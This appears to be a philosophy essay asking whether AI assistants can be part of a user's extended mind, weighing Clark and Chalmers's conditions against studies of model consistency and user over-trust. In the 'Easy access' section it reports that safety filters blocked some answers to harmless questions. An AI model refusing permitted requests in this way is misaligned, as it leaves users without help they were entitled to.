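# Are AI assistants part of the user's mind, and who is the author of what they help to write?

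## The extended mind thesis and its four conditions

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside a person's body can be literal parts of that person's thinking or beliefs. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in *The extended mind* (1998), a short article whose best-known example is a man with a paper notebook. Much has since been written for and against the thesis.

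The thesis can now be applied to AI assistants, which complete, rewrite or draft text, or answer questions, for a user. These products are built on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Someone who writes with an assistant all day relies on it somewhat as the man relies on his notebook, although the man wrote every word in the notebook himself. If the assistant is part of the user's mind, some of what it supplies may already count as the user's own thought. If it is more like a colleague or a reference book, the user has to do something further before its words and opinions become the user's own. Clark still approaches the question in the thesis's original terms, and *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) rests on the idea that building hybrid thinking systems, with non-biological parts, is basic to human nature.

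Nobody disputes that notebooks and calculators help people think. Philosophers call an outside aid that supports thinking without being part of it a scaffold, and a cautious reader could describe every example below that way. Clark and Chalmers made the stronger claim that some outside aids are part of a person's thinking. Their view also differs from the externalism of Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, who had argued that what a person's thoughts are about depends on that person's surroundings and history. On that view, a man who grew up around water still has thoughts about water just after he is moved to a planet whose lakes hold a different liquid. But the lakes of his childhood no longer guide him. Clark and Chalmers were interested in outside things that guide people from moment to moment, so they called their position active externalism.

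### Tetris and the parity principle

The first case in "The Extended Mind" is a person who looks at geometric shapes on a screen and has to say whether each would fit a given socket. She can turn the shape in her imagination, press a button that turns it on the screen, or, at some point in the future, use a neural implant that turns it as fast as the computer does. Turning the shape in her imagination is plainly thinking, and using the implant seems to be thinking too. Yet the implant and the button carry out the same sort of computation. They differ in that the implant is inside the skull, but whether the mind ends at the skull is the question in dispute.

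In the video game Tetris, players steer falling shapes into gaps and can press a button to rotate them. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to line it up once they know. Kirsh and Maglio called this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world in order to help somebody think. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is not an epistemic action if its only purpose is to fill the hole.

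Clark and Chalmers drew on cases like this for what later writers call the parity principle. It holds that if a process would count as thinking when done in the head, it also counts as thinking when done outside it. In his 2010 essay *Memento's Revenge*, Clark described the principle as a rule of thumb and supported it with another Tetris player, a Martian born with fast-rotation machinery in its head. Few people would hesitate to call the Martian's rotations mental, and the machinery does the same thing as the Tetris button.

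Critics soon pointed out that a screen rotates an image by quite different physics from the brain. Clark replied that the parity principle requires the outer process to match the brain process only in its role in guiding thought and behaviour. This is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of. A reader who rejects functionalism will have little reason to accept the parity principle.

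Another, simpler objection is that the player leaves the button behind when he gets up, and perhaps real thinking uses only what a person can take anywhere. Clark and Chalmers saw some merit in this objection, but they concluded that the link between the person and the tool has to be reliable. An engineer who always carries a slide rule on his belt has such a link. The brain isn't perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk.

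### Inga and Otto

Someone could accept all of this argument about processing and still hold that beliefs stay in the head. The notebook example is meant to show that beliefs can extend beyond the head.

Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that both already believed the museum was on 53rd Street, Inga before she consulted her memory and Otto before he consulted his notebook.

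1. Inga believed it before she thought about it. Hers was a standing belief, one that a person holds while not thinking of it, and most beliefs are like that.
2. Her stored memory counts as a belief because of the part it plays. It is there when she needs it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition it explains why she walks where she does.
3. The entry in the notebook plays the same part for Otto.
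4. The entry's being outside his skin is no reason, taken alone, to treat it differently.
5. So Otto believed it too, before he opened the notebook.

Most objections are to step 3. Critics say that Otto at first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a new belief about the street when he looked. Clark calls this reply the "Otto 2-step" and says it is still the most common one. He answers that one could equally say Inga believed only that her memory held the address, consulted her memory, and then formed a belief about the street. Nobody describes Inga this way, because the extra step explains nothing. It explains nothing about Otto either, because he uses the notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory.

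That is a good answer for Otto, but it depends on his using the notebook without thinking about it. Someone who wonders whether to trust his notebook does have beliefs about it, and the two-step description fits him fairly well.

Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st. Their brains are the same, so if their beliefs differ, the difference lies in the notebooks. Anyone who accepts that their beliefs differ must also accept that a wrong entry in the right kind of resource is a false belief of its owner, even before he looks at it again.

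Clark and Chalmers argue that the differences between Otto and Inga are shallow. Otto might lose his notebook, but a surgeon might also tamper with Inga's brain. He showers without the notebook, but nobody thinks Inga's beliefs vanish while she sleeps. His access to the information is slower than hers, but they imagine a friend of Inga's, Lucy, whose access is also slow because her memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and Lucy still has beliefs. Otto also has to read his information from a page. Clark and Chalmers compare him to the Terminator, the film robot whose memories appear as text in his field of vision, and ask why the way a memory feels on retrieval should decide whether it is a belief.

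Clark and Chalmers also concede that ordinary usage may not count Otto as a believer, and they decline to argue about it. They claim that the word "belief" *ought* to cover him, because the wider notion is more unified and explains more. Their argument is therefore partly a proposal about how to define a concept, and a critic can reject that proposal without getting any fact about Otto wrong.

### Thinking with a thing and believing by means of it

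The Tetris and notebook examples support separate claims. The Tetris player's thinking is a process that lasts a second or so and includes the button. Otto has a standing belief, which lasts for months, mostly while the notebook is shut. Chalmers (2019), in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, explains that the original article treated processes and states separately because it is not obvious that if one extends, the other does. Carter and Kallestrup (2018), in *Extended circularity*, argue more firmly that extended thinking does not entail extended belief, and note that philosophers often accept the first and resist the second. They add that Clark moves freely between the two in later work only because he takes beliefs to be processes, which most philosophers do not.

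The distinction between extended thinking and extended belief matters for AI assistants, because an assistant could easily qualify as part of a user's thinking without its answers qualifying as the user's beliefs. Suppose a student works out the structure of an argument by trading drafts with an assistant for an hour. There is a case for counting the exchange as part of her thinking, much as Clark and Chalmers count rearranging Scrabble tiles as part of a player's thought. But this does not mean she already believes whatever the assistant would tell her tomorrow about the population of Peru.

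The extended mind thesis also leaves open who is responsible for what extended thinking produces. Chalmers, who defends the thesis, describes the writing of the 1998 article as thinking distributed across two men, notes on paper and some computer files. He still says that Clark set it in motion and bears primary responsibility for it.

"The Extended Mind" (1998) allows that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone, and Chalmers still doubts that it extends beyond the brain.

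### The four conditions

If Otto's notebook counts, a reader will want to know what else does. Clark and Chalmers did not think every puzzle case had a definite answer. They listed four features of the notebook that make the notion of belief apply so clearly to Otto:

1. *Constant use.* When the information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. *Easy access.* He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
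3. *Automatic endorsement.* On retrieving the information he accepts it, without checking.
4. *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

These are usually called "conditions", though that word is a little stronger than the text supports. Clark and Chalmers describe a clear case and say that the notion of belief gradually ceases to apply as other cases lack its features. A traveller who consults a guidebook once does not thereby have standing beliefs about its contents, and the owner of a Filofax (a loose-leaf personal organiser) who often answers "I don't know" without opening it very clearly doesn't either. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Certain files on one's own computer might pass,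 as might another person, such as a long-standing partner or the waiter at a favourite restaurant who remembers what one likes to eat. For cases in between, there may be no fact of the matter, or the answer may depend on the purpose of the question.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary for belief. They called its status "arguable", because a person can perhaps acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without ever having consciously accepted it. If past endorsement is necessary, then what Otto believes today depends partly on his history, and two people whose notebooks guide them identically from now on could still differ in what they believe. In a footnote, they suggest that one might drop the historical element, or keep it as long as present features matter most. The choice makes no difference in Otto's case, since he wrote the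 entries, but it matters a great deal for a user whose assistant produces sentences that nobody has seen before, and the dispute is still open.

Later versions of the list often omit past endorsement. Clark gives three criteria: the resource is reliably available and typically invoked; the person more or less automatically endorses what it yields, trusting it about as much as a clear memory; and the information is easily accessible when required. He thinks Otto's notebook meets these criteria, but a book in his home library does not, and neither does Google on a mobile phone, which he thinks fails on endorsement. Carter and Kallestrup also list three criteria, and report that Clark's have become known as the "trust and glue" conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists three too, and uses the same phrase for large language models. Because the lists differ, it helps to check which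 one a writer means by "trust and glue" in discussions of AI. Chalmers keeps past endorsement as a possible answer to the cognitive bloat objection, which is that loose conditions would imply that a person believes everything in any trusted source.

The list's purpose has also changed. The four features from 1998 were meant to show when stored information counts as a *belief*, whereas Clark's three are criteria for counting a *resource* as part of someone's cognitive system. Endorsement makes sense as a test of stored information, but it is less clear what it would mean for a Tetris player to endorse a rotated shape, beyond believing what she sees.

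### Chalmers's restatement

Chalmers later noticed that the 1998 article never quite states a single official thesis. The closest statement he found was that external things can partly constitute a person's cognitive processes and mental states when they play the right role in driving cognition. He now thinks this wording is too weak.

Clark himself had described a case that is a problem for the old wording. Diva suffers slight brain damage and can no longer do division. Engineers connect a silicon circuit outside her head directly to her brain, and she can divide as before. Under that wording, Diva has an extended mind. But the best-known opponents of the thesis, including the philosophers Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, readily accept that her thinking extends. The philosopher Katalin Farkas argued in 2012 that a thesis its leading critics accept cannot be what they have been arguing about, and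 Chalmers concedes the point.

One repair would be to restrict the thesis to existing technology, but today's science fiction may be on sale in twenty years, and Chalmers wanted a thesis whose truth does not change with each new product. The philosopher Ned Block, a colleague of Chalmers's, likes to say that the thesis was false when Clark and Chalmers wrote the article and that smartphones have since made it true. Chalmers instead restates the thesis to say that outside things can partly constitute a person's thinking and mental states *in virtue of the person's interacting with them through perception and action*. Otto reads his notebook and writes in it. The Tetris player sees the shape and presses the button. Diva does not interact with her circuit in this way, so her case no longer bears on the question.

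With the new wording, Chalmers retracts the old article's suggestion that Otto's looking in his notebook is not really perception and that moving Scrabble tiles is not really action. He now calls this "something of a stretch", since Otto is plainly seeing a page. For anyone who still objects to the words "perception" and "action", he offers "sensorimotor interaction" as a substitute.

People use AI assistants by typing or speaking to them and reading or hearing the result, so assistants fall under the restated thesis. The Diva case does not support counting them as part of the mind, because showing that a chip wired into the brain could be part of a mind does not show that a chat window could be. The restatement also lets critics object that perception and action are the boundaries of the mind. Chalmers considers this the strongest objection.

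### Three uses of an assistant

The same AI assistant can do jobs that differ in the ways that mattered to Clark and Chalmers, so it may count as part of the user's mind in one job but not in another.

When an assistant completes a sentence, the user types a few words, the assistant proposes the next few, and the user accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. The exchange is quick and happens while the user is writing. Of all the uses of an assistant, this one looks most like the Tetris button, and it mainly raises the question of whether the user's thinking process extends into the assistant.

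When an assistant rewrites a draft, it returns a shorter, smoother or more formal version of the user's text. The ideas were already the user's, so they may meet something like the condition of past endorsement, but the new wording does not. Rewording can also change a claim. If "may cause" becomes "causes", the writer is committed to a stronger claim than before.

When a user asks a question or describes a text to be drafted, the assistant supplies most or all of the words. To an observer, this resembles Otto looking up an address, but Otto finds an entry he made earlier, while the assistant generates its answer at the time of the request.

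Answering and drafting also vary with whether the assistant keeps information about the user from one conversation to the next. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe a system that helps show what such a store adds. They connected a language model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. A separate program searched the database for passages relevant to each question and gave them to the model with the question. The model thus drew on two kinds of memory, the internal settings it had acquired in training and an external store, which Smart and colleagues compare to Otto's notebook. In their comparison the model takes Otto's place, and they ask whether the *model* has an extended system. They conclude that it does not, partly because the separate program, rather than the model, starts the search.

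With the human user back in Otto's place, the store comes fairly close to the notebook if it holds notes that the user wrote or approved. But if the assistant compiled the notes itself, from guesses about what the user likes and thinks, the user may never have endorsed any of them.

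## Does an AI assistant meet the four conditions?

The four conditions apply to one person's use of one assistant for one kind of information. If someone constantly relies on an assistant for spelling but never asks it about politics, her use of it can meet the conditions for spelling but not for politics.

Most uses of an assistant meet some of the conditions and fail others, so it matters how much a single failure counts. Aizawa, in the blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, took the conditions to be necessary and sufficient. Chalmers replied in the comments that they are certainly not necessary. He thought that together they are close to sufficient, and that failing too many may indicate that something is not a belief. On this view, no fixed number of conditions has to be met, and a reader has to weigh each failure.

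### Constant use

An assistant meets this condition if the user habitually consults it first when its information would be relevant, as Otto does with his notebook. How often someone uses an assistant overall is a poor guide to this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. A person who does so for recipes and translations may still write all her letters alone.

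Many people who have an assistant at hand don't consult it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with a chatbot on the same page. In their first experiment, participants who had the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. In the second, 170 of 485 participants used it once or not at all. Otto consults his notebook far more consistently, although he has had time to form a habit and these participants had only a few minutes.

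Sentence completion is harder to judge, because the suggestions appear whether or not the writer wants them. One way to tell whether she relies on them is to see whether she slows down, or waits for a suggestion, when they stop.

### Easy access

An assistant meets this condition if the user can almost always get what she needs from it with little effort. Unlike Otto's notebook, most assistants run on a company's computers, so she can use them only when her connection and the service are working. Clark himself worries in New Scientist that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services fail, for instance in a power cut.

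Brief outages still don't disqualify an assistant. A user whose assistant is down for an hour a month is in much the same position as Inga when she is asleep. The comparison doesn't hold for a user who needs the assistant at home but has it only at the office.

Access can also fail while the service is running. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Although the questions were harmless, safety filters blocked 1.6% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.6% from the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Only Anthropic's models had this problem. These rates are low, but a notebook has no filter that can block access to what is written in it.

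#### When the company replaces the model

A more awkward case is when one model replaces another. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, then a newly released Google model, while preparing their test. By the time they ran the final evaluation some months later, it was no longer available, and requests for it went to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Someone who relied on the old model would still have got an answer to every question, but from a different model.

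Sleep does not do this to Inga, who still believes when she wakes up that the museum is on 53rd Street. Replacing a model is more like swapping Otto's notebook overnight for a different one, which may well be better. In the same test, Claude Fable 5.2 was far more consistent than Claude Fable 5.1. Changing the settings can matter as much as changing the model. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model in the test, lost at least 18 percentage points on the main measure when it ran with less reasoning.

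The notes an assistant keeps about its user are distinct from the model that generates the answers. If the notes carry over unchanged to the new model, the user keeps the part that most resembles Otto's notebook. But her trust in the generated answers was based on her experience with the old model, so she has to build it again with the new one.

#### Stored notes that nobody finds

Clark expects personalised AI to make mind extension routine. In an interview that Downes quotes, he adds that the outside information must be "properly integrated" with what the person already knows. For an assistant's memory, this depends first on whether the assistant retrieves the right note when the user needs it.

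Smart and colleagues found that their model could miss a fact that was in its store of Clark's publications. One of his books mentions his cat, Lolo. When they cut the publications into paragraphs, the search found the right passage and the model answered a question about Lolo correctly. When they cut them into longer sections, the search missed the passage, and the model's answer showed no sign that Clark had a cat. The search compares the overall meaning of the question with that of each piece of text, and one sentence about a cat hardly affects the overall meaning of a long section.

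A note can therefore be stored in an assistant's memory and still be practically inaccessible. The same is true of human memory. A commenter under Aizawa's post pointed out that people with Alzheimer's disease often fail to recall things that are still in their minds, and that healthy people sometimes do too. An occasional failure to retrieve a note is compatible with easy access. But when Otto can't find an entry, he can look through his notebook page by page. The user of an assistant can do the equivalent only if the product lets her read the list of notes, and if it doesn't, her access is worse than Otto's.

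#### Who starts the search

Smart and colleagues argued that their model did not have an extended system. Their reasoning also helps us assess the human user, because it depends on two features of Otto's case that people seldom spell out.

Otto can get the address only from his notebook, but the model did not depend entirely on its store. When the store was switched off and the model was told to impersonate Clark, it answered some of the questions nearly as well, presumably because its training had included his work. Smart and colleagues therefore imagine an Inga who remembers the address but habitually looks it up in a notebook. They conclude that having the memory as well makes no difference, as long as she actually relies on the notebook. If she reads the entry but then relies on her memory, the notebook has no part in her belief. The same holds for a user who could recall her own opinion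 but usually asks her assistant for it.

Otto also opens the notebook himself, whereas a separate program retrieved the results for the model. The lead author found this objection decisive, though not all three authors agreed. They compare the program to a helper, George, who looks things up for Otto. If George acts on Otto's request, or keeps track of what Otto needs, the store might still count as Otto's.

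A human user does better on this point than the model did, because nothing happens until she types. Some newer systems let the model decide when to search, and it searches the store only when it predicts that its answer would be poor otherwise. Smart and colleagues welcome this design because it removes their objection in the model's case. But it creates a new uncertainty for the user, because the model may never retrieve her note if it predicts a good answer without it.

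### Should consistency be a condition?

Clark and Chalmers did not list consistency as a condition, and for a notebook they did not need to, because Otto finds the same entry whenever and however he looks it up. A language model generates a new answer each time, and the answer can change with the wording of the question or from one run to the next.

Kelly and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their questions come in 136 groups of four. The four questions in a group test the same simple skill at the same difficulty, with different names, a different order of clauses or a different picture. The researchers ran every question six times on each model, and from the results they worked out three figures for the five most consistent models:

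- On a single try, they answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly.
- The chance that four tries at the same question would all be correct was between 94% and 98%.
- The chance that four tries at each of the four related questions, 16 in all, would be correct averaged 86%.

A small error rate also adds up over a day. If an assistant is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, a user who consults it 20 times and checks nothing has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of accepting at least one wrong answer.

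The calculation is fair for 20 different questions but not for one question asked 20 times. If errors on a repeated question were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four tries in a row right only about 89% of the time, and the leading models did clearly better. They mostly get a particular question right every time or wrong every time. The test is also harder than everyday use, because its designers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. If accuracy were 99.5% per consultation, the chance of 20 correct answers would rise to about 90%.

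Clark and Chalmers's remark that brains fail too applies here to some extent. If an error rate of 3% excluded an assistant from the mind, it would exclude most brains as well. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each group, and those people were right 91% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a person with that record would get 20 such questions all correct about 15% of the time. Even the 91% figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had already thrown out every question that fewer than three of the four people could answer.

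The better argument for a consistency condition is that the user has a definite belief only if the assistant's answers are consistent. Accuracy has little to do with it. Twin Otto's notebook gives the wrong street, but it always gives the same one, so he has a definite but false belief. Now suppose that an assistant would answer "53rd Street" to one wording of a question and "51st Street" to another. Before she asks, the user has no standing belief about the street, because nothing settles which belief it would be.

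Consistency therefore belongs among the conditions for standing beliefs. It could be a fifth condition or part of easy access, since information that changes whenever someone looks for it was not really available. It need not be perfect, because human recall also varies with the prompt. Consistency matters much less for extended thinking, where two different suggestions for the end of a sentence can both be useful.

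The 86% figure is only a rough guide to consistency in this sense. Kelly and colleagues count a model as reliable when it is consistently *right*, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right on only some tries. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. On groups that used only text, the nine leading models scored between 83% and 97%.

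This test includes only questions with a correct answer, but many of the things people ask an assistant don't have one. It therefore doesn't show whether an assistant would take the same side twice on a planning dispute. A user can check by asking on different days and in different words. If the answers agree in substance, the assistant passes for that topic.

### Maintainability

Since companies keep changing their assistants, meeting the conditions once may not be enough. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes adding a condition called maintainability to Clark's three. The person must keep checking whether the outside resource still meets the other conditions, and stop using it if it doesn't.

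The argument is that testing a resource's trustworthiness only when a person adopts it would make no sense, because then it would not matter if the resource became untrustworthy a week later. A notebook seldom becomes unreliable without its owner noticing, but an AI system can change, and it can also change its user. Oliveira cites research in which music recommendations shifted people's preferences, though no one had designed them to. The proposal therefore also requires the system to be subordinate to the human by design and to have an off switch. Oliveira advises people not to join their minds to such systems until they understand them better.

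The proposal is hard to reconcile with the endorsement condition. In Clark's version, which Oliveira accepts, the person does not usually subject the information to critical scrutiny, yet constant evaluation looks very much like critical scrutiny. The two are compatible if the person reviews the assistant every so often and otherwise accepts its answers, much as people have their eyes tested every year or two and trust them in between. But Oliveira wants the human to decide whether to keep the system going each time it has to act.

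On that stricter reading, Otto would fail, and so would Inga, who has never systematically checked her memory. Under the parity principle, a condition that ordinary memory doesn't meet can't be required for something to count as a belief. Maintainability works better as advice about which resources a person should use in her thinking and continue to use. For example, she should test an assistant again after the company changes the model, before trusting it as she did before.

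### Automatic endorsement: what users do

The condition concerns whether people accept an assistant's answers unchecked, not whether they should. In his comments on Aizawa's post, Chalmers explained that by "endorse" he and Clark meant, more or less, consciously believing something at the time. A user meets the condition if reading the answer is enough to make her believe it, but not if she first has to decide whether to.

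There may be little difference between reading something and believing it anyway. Another commenter mentioned that, according to work by the psychologist Gilbert, people by default accept what they take in and need effort to reject it.

Shaw and Nave tested how far this goes with an assistant that is sometimes wrong. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that springs to mind and a correct answer that takes some thought. The assistant was a version of ChatGPT built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants could choose whether to ask it and could write down any answer.

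The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom worked without the assistant. Those who consulted the assistant followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

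In a later experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made little difference. People followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Money and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. So even people who had a reason to be careful and could see the assistant making mistakes followed its wrong advice more often than not.

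The 79.8% overstates how often the assistant led people astray, because the wrong answers were the tempting ones and many participants would have given them without help. We can make a rough estimate of the assistant's effect by assuming that people who ignored it did about as well as people who never had it, as the second experiment found. On that assumption, people in the first experiment who consulted a wrong assistant solved about 19% of the puzzles but would have solved about 46% alone. So on roughly a quarter of all the puzzles, the bad advice led them to a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right. In the remaining cases, they would have made the same mistake anyway or they answered correctly despite the advice.

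Some participants whose answers matched the assistant's may have worked through its explanation and found it convincing. But people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers they had received went up. This is at least what we would expect if most of them accepted the answers without checking them.

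A workplace survey supports the same conclusion. In a 2025 study summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. Many users therefore probably meet the condition of automatic endorsement for factual and reasoning questions. Results from puzzles with a single right answer are weaker evidence about opinions, where a user may already have a view to defend.

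### Automatic endorsement: what users should do

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not always irrational, because deferring to a system can be the best policy if it is better than the person at the task. The assistant in their study was wrong about half the time, far worse than any current product, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, a little more than the 46% that people solved alone. Someone whose assistant is right 97% of the time, on problems that she gets right less than half the time, would make many more mistakes if she insisted on her own answers.

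A sensible user would trust an answer less when the stakes are high or when there are signs that it might be wrong. People often know when their own memory is hazy, but assistants give such signs less reliably. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, most of the wrong answers came without a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. An AI judge labelled the responses. It looked only at failures, so these figures don't show how often the models hedge when they are right.

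### The endorsement dilemma

These findings create a problem for anyone who wants to count assistants as parts of the mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that a language model fails the condition when someone uses it well, because a sensible person checks what it says, whereas Otto does not check his notebook. The model is then "consulted, not extended". An assistant does meet the condition if its user carelessly accepts whatever appears on the screen, so it seems that an assistant can become part of a person's mind only if the person uses it badly.

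*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* replies by dropping the condition that the user must accept the assistant's output automatically. It adopts the idea of "AI extenders" from a 2019 article by Hernández-Orallo and Vold. An extender adds to what a person can do, whether or not she accepts its output automatically. Unlike a notebook, it adapts to her and has abilities of its own. This creates new risks, such as that she loses the skill it extends or that someone manipulates her through it. The idea is a reasonable way to describe abilities, but it doesn't help decide what the user believes, because a person can make excellent use of an extender while doubting everything it tells her.

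Another reply is to accept the result. The conditions describe what is part of someone's mind, and a mind can include things that are wrong. Twin Otto's wrong entry is one of his beliefs because he trusts it. If a careless user trusts an assistant in the same way, her mind may contain the assistant's errors, which is bad for her but doesn't count against the thesis. This reply is consistent, but whether meeting the conditions is enough to make the assistant part of her mind is a separate question.

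Aizawa's post challenges the automatic endorsement condition with an example about human memory. Dotto has a normal memory for faces and always recalls the correct names, but he distrusts them and never relies on them. If automatic endorsement were necessary, Dotto would have no memory of these names, which seems absurd. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf replied that Dotto remembers that a woman's name is Betty but doesn't believe it. On this view, trust turns a remembered item into a belief, but an item can be in the mind without being trusted.

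Weiskopf's distinction makes the dilemma much less serious. A careful user who checks each answer does not believe it until she has checked it, so it was not already her standing belief. But her exchange with the assistant may still be part of her thinking, just as Dotto's distrusted names are part of his mental life. Failing the endorsement test for belief does not rule out extended thinking, because, as the Tetris example showed, it is hard even to say what endorsement would mean there.

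Clark asks only for "more or less" automatic endorsement, so a user who checks some of her assistant's answers could still meet this condition. Most people trust their memory for their friends' names and double-check it for passwords, and nobody concludes that their memory lies outside their mind. A user could likewise learn which kinds of question her assistant answers reliably, accept those answers, and check the rest. Her critical habits would determine when she trusts it, and within those limits her trust would be as automatic as Otto's.

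The third experiment by Shaw and Nave suggests that people can learn selective trust to some extent. With money and feedback, participants followed correct advice slightly more often than the comparison group (92.2% against 87.6%) and wrong advice much less often (57.7% against 80.0%), so they had become more discriminating and not just more suspicious. But they found out after every puzzle whether they were right, whereas someone who asks an assistant about planning law usually doesn't. For beliefs, selective trust is the best reply to the dilemma, but it applies only to the kinds of answer on which the user has had a fair chance to find out how good the assistant is.

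### Past endorsement and cognitive bloat

Whether information meets the condition of past endorsement depends on its history. A note that the user typed into the assistant's memory meets it, but one that the assistant compiled by itself does not. If the user later reads the compiled note and approves it, the note comes close to meeting the condition, because she has consciously accepted it and her approval is why it is still there.

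Text that the assistant has just generated always fails the condition that the user accepted it in the past, because nobody has seen it before. It can meet the condition later. If a user reads a draft, agrees with it and saves it, then by the following week it is something like an entry in Otto's notebook. This depends on whether she really read it, which is hard to judge from her edits. Writers tend to change little in AI drafts, and someone who skimmed would make as few changes as someone who agreed with every word.

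So a great deal depends on whether past endorsement is needed at all. The main argument for keeping it comes from the philosopher Robert Rupert, whose 2004 article *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* (2020) discusses. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the other three conditions are enough for belief.
2. Otto uses a telephone service that gives out people's numbers. He calls it whenever he needs a number, always gets through, and accepts what it tells him.
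3. Then Otto already believes every number the service could give him, including the numbers of strangers he will never call.
4. But he plainly doesn't.

The same goes for any web page that someone visits often and trusts. The philosopher Mark Rowlands called this overextension of the mind cognitive bloat. The past-endorsement condition prevents it, because Otto never consciously accepted the strangers' numbers. But the condition has to apply to each item of information separately. If Otto only had to have accepted the telephone service as a good source, all the numbers would again count as part of his mind.

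Rupert also pointed out a problem with keeping the condition. Conscious endorsement seems to happen inside the head. If an outside item becomes a belief only after an inner act of approval, then the traditional subject inside the skull still decides what belongs to the mind, a privilege the extended mind thesis was supposed to end. The condition also looks arbitrary if, as Clark and Chalmers suspected, ordinary beliefs don't require it, because a notebook would then have to meet a stricter standard than a brain.

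In a 2008 book, Clark wrote that the past-endorsement condition "looks too strong", but that dropping it "opens the floodgates". *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* tries to avoid both problems by rejecting the condition while keeping its link to consciousness. It proposes that transparent access marks something as mental, meaning that people have direct access to their own mental states and act on them without asking whether they are really theirs. By this standard, an assistant in a separate window would usually fail, because the user has to put a question to it and then read the reply. Suggestions that appear in the middle of her own sentence are more likely to pass. But the standard may be too generous when people absorb an assistant's reasoning and forget where it came from, which Shaw and Nave think can happen.

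Assistants make the bloat worse than in Rupert's example. A telephone service has a long but finite list, with one number for each person, whereas an assistant can answer almost any question. If past endorsement were not required, a trusting user would already believe all of those answers, and she would believe contradictory things where the answer varies with the wording. A consistency condition would remove the contradictions, but she would still believe every answer the assistant would give consistently, such as the population of every town in Peru.

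For standing beliefs, then, dropping the condition seems to cause more problems than keeping it. Rupert's complaint about privilege is fair, but a defender of the thesis can accept it, because Otto's beliefs can be in his notebook even if Otto, and not the notebook, decided what to write there. Clark similarly describes thinking as centred on the organism but not confined to it. The condition doesn't apply to extended thinking, because no one has to approve a rotated Tetris shape in advance. It therefore rules out freshly generated text as a belief the user already had, but leaves open whether generating that text was part of her thinking.

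### A letter about a bypass

Within one afternoon's work, an assistant can meet some of the conditions and fail others, as an invented case shows. Nora is writing to her council about a planned bypass. In the spring she typed into her assistant's memory that she opposes the northern route because it would cut through the allotments, and she asks for her notes whenever she writes about the town. When she types "Heavy traffic on Mill Road already makes it", the assistant suggests "difficult for older residents to cross", and she accepts with a keystroke. Then she asks for a paragraph on whether lorries should pay a toll to use the bypass, a question she has never considered. The assistant writes one in favour of a toll.

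| Condition | The stored view on the route | The completed sentence | The drafted view on tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Passes, because she rarely writes about the town without asking for her notes | Passes if she relies on suggestions as she writes; doubtful if she would type on without them | Fails, because she has never consulted the assistant about tolls |
| Easy access | Passes if the search finds the note or she can open the list herself | Passes while the service is running | Fails as a stored view: no text existed until she asked, and another wording might have produced the opposite view |
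| Automatic endorsement | Passes if she reads the note and still accepts it | Passes if she believes the claim on reading it; fails if she only likes the sound of it | Passes if she believes the paragraph as soon as she reads it; fails if she weighs it first |
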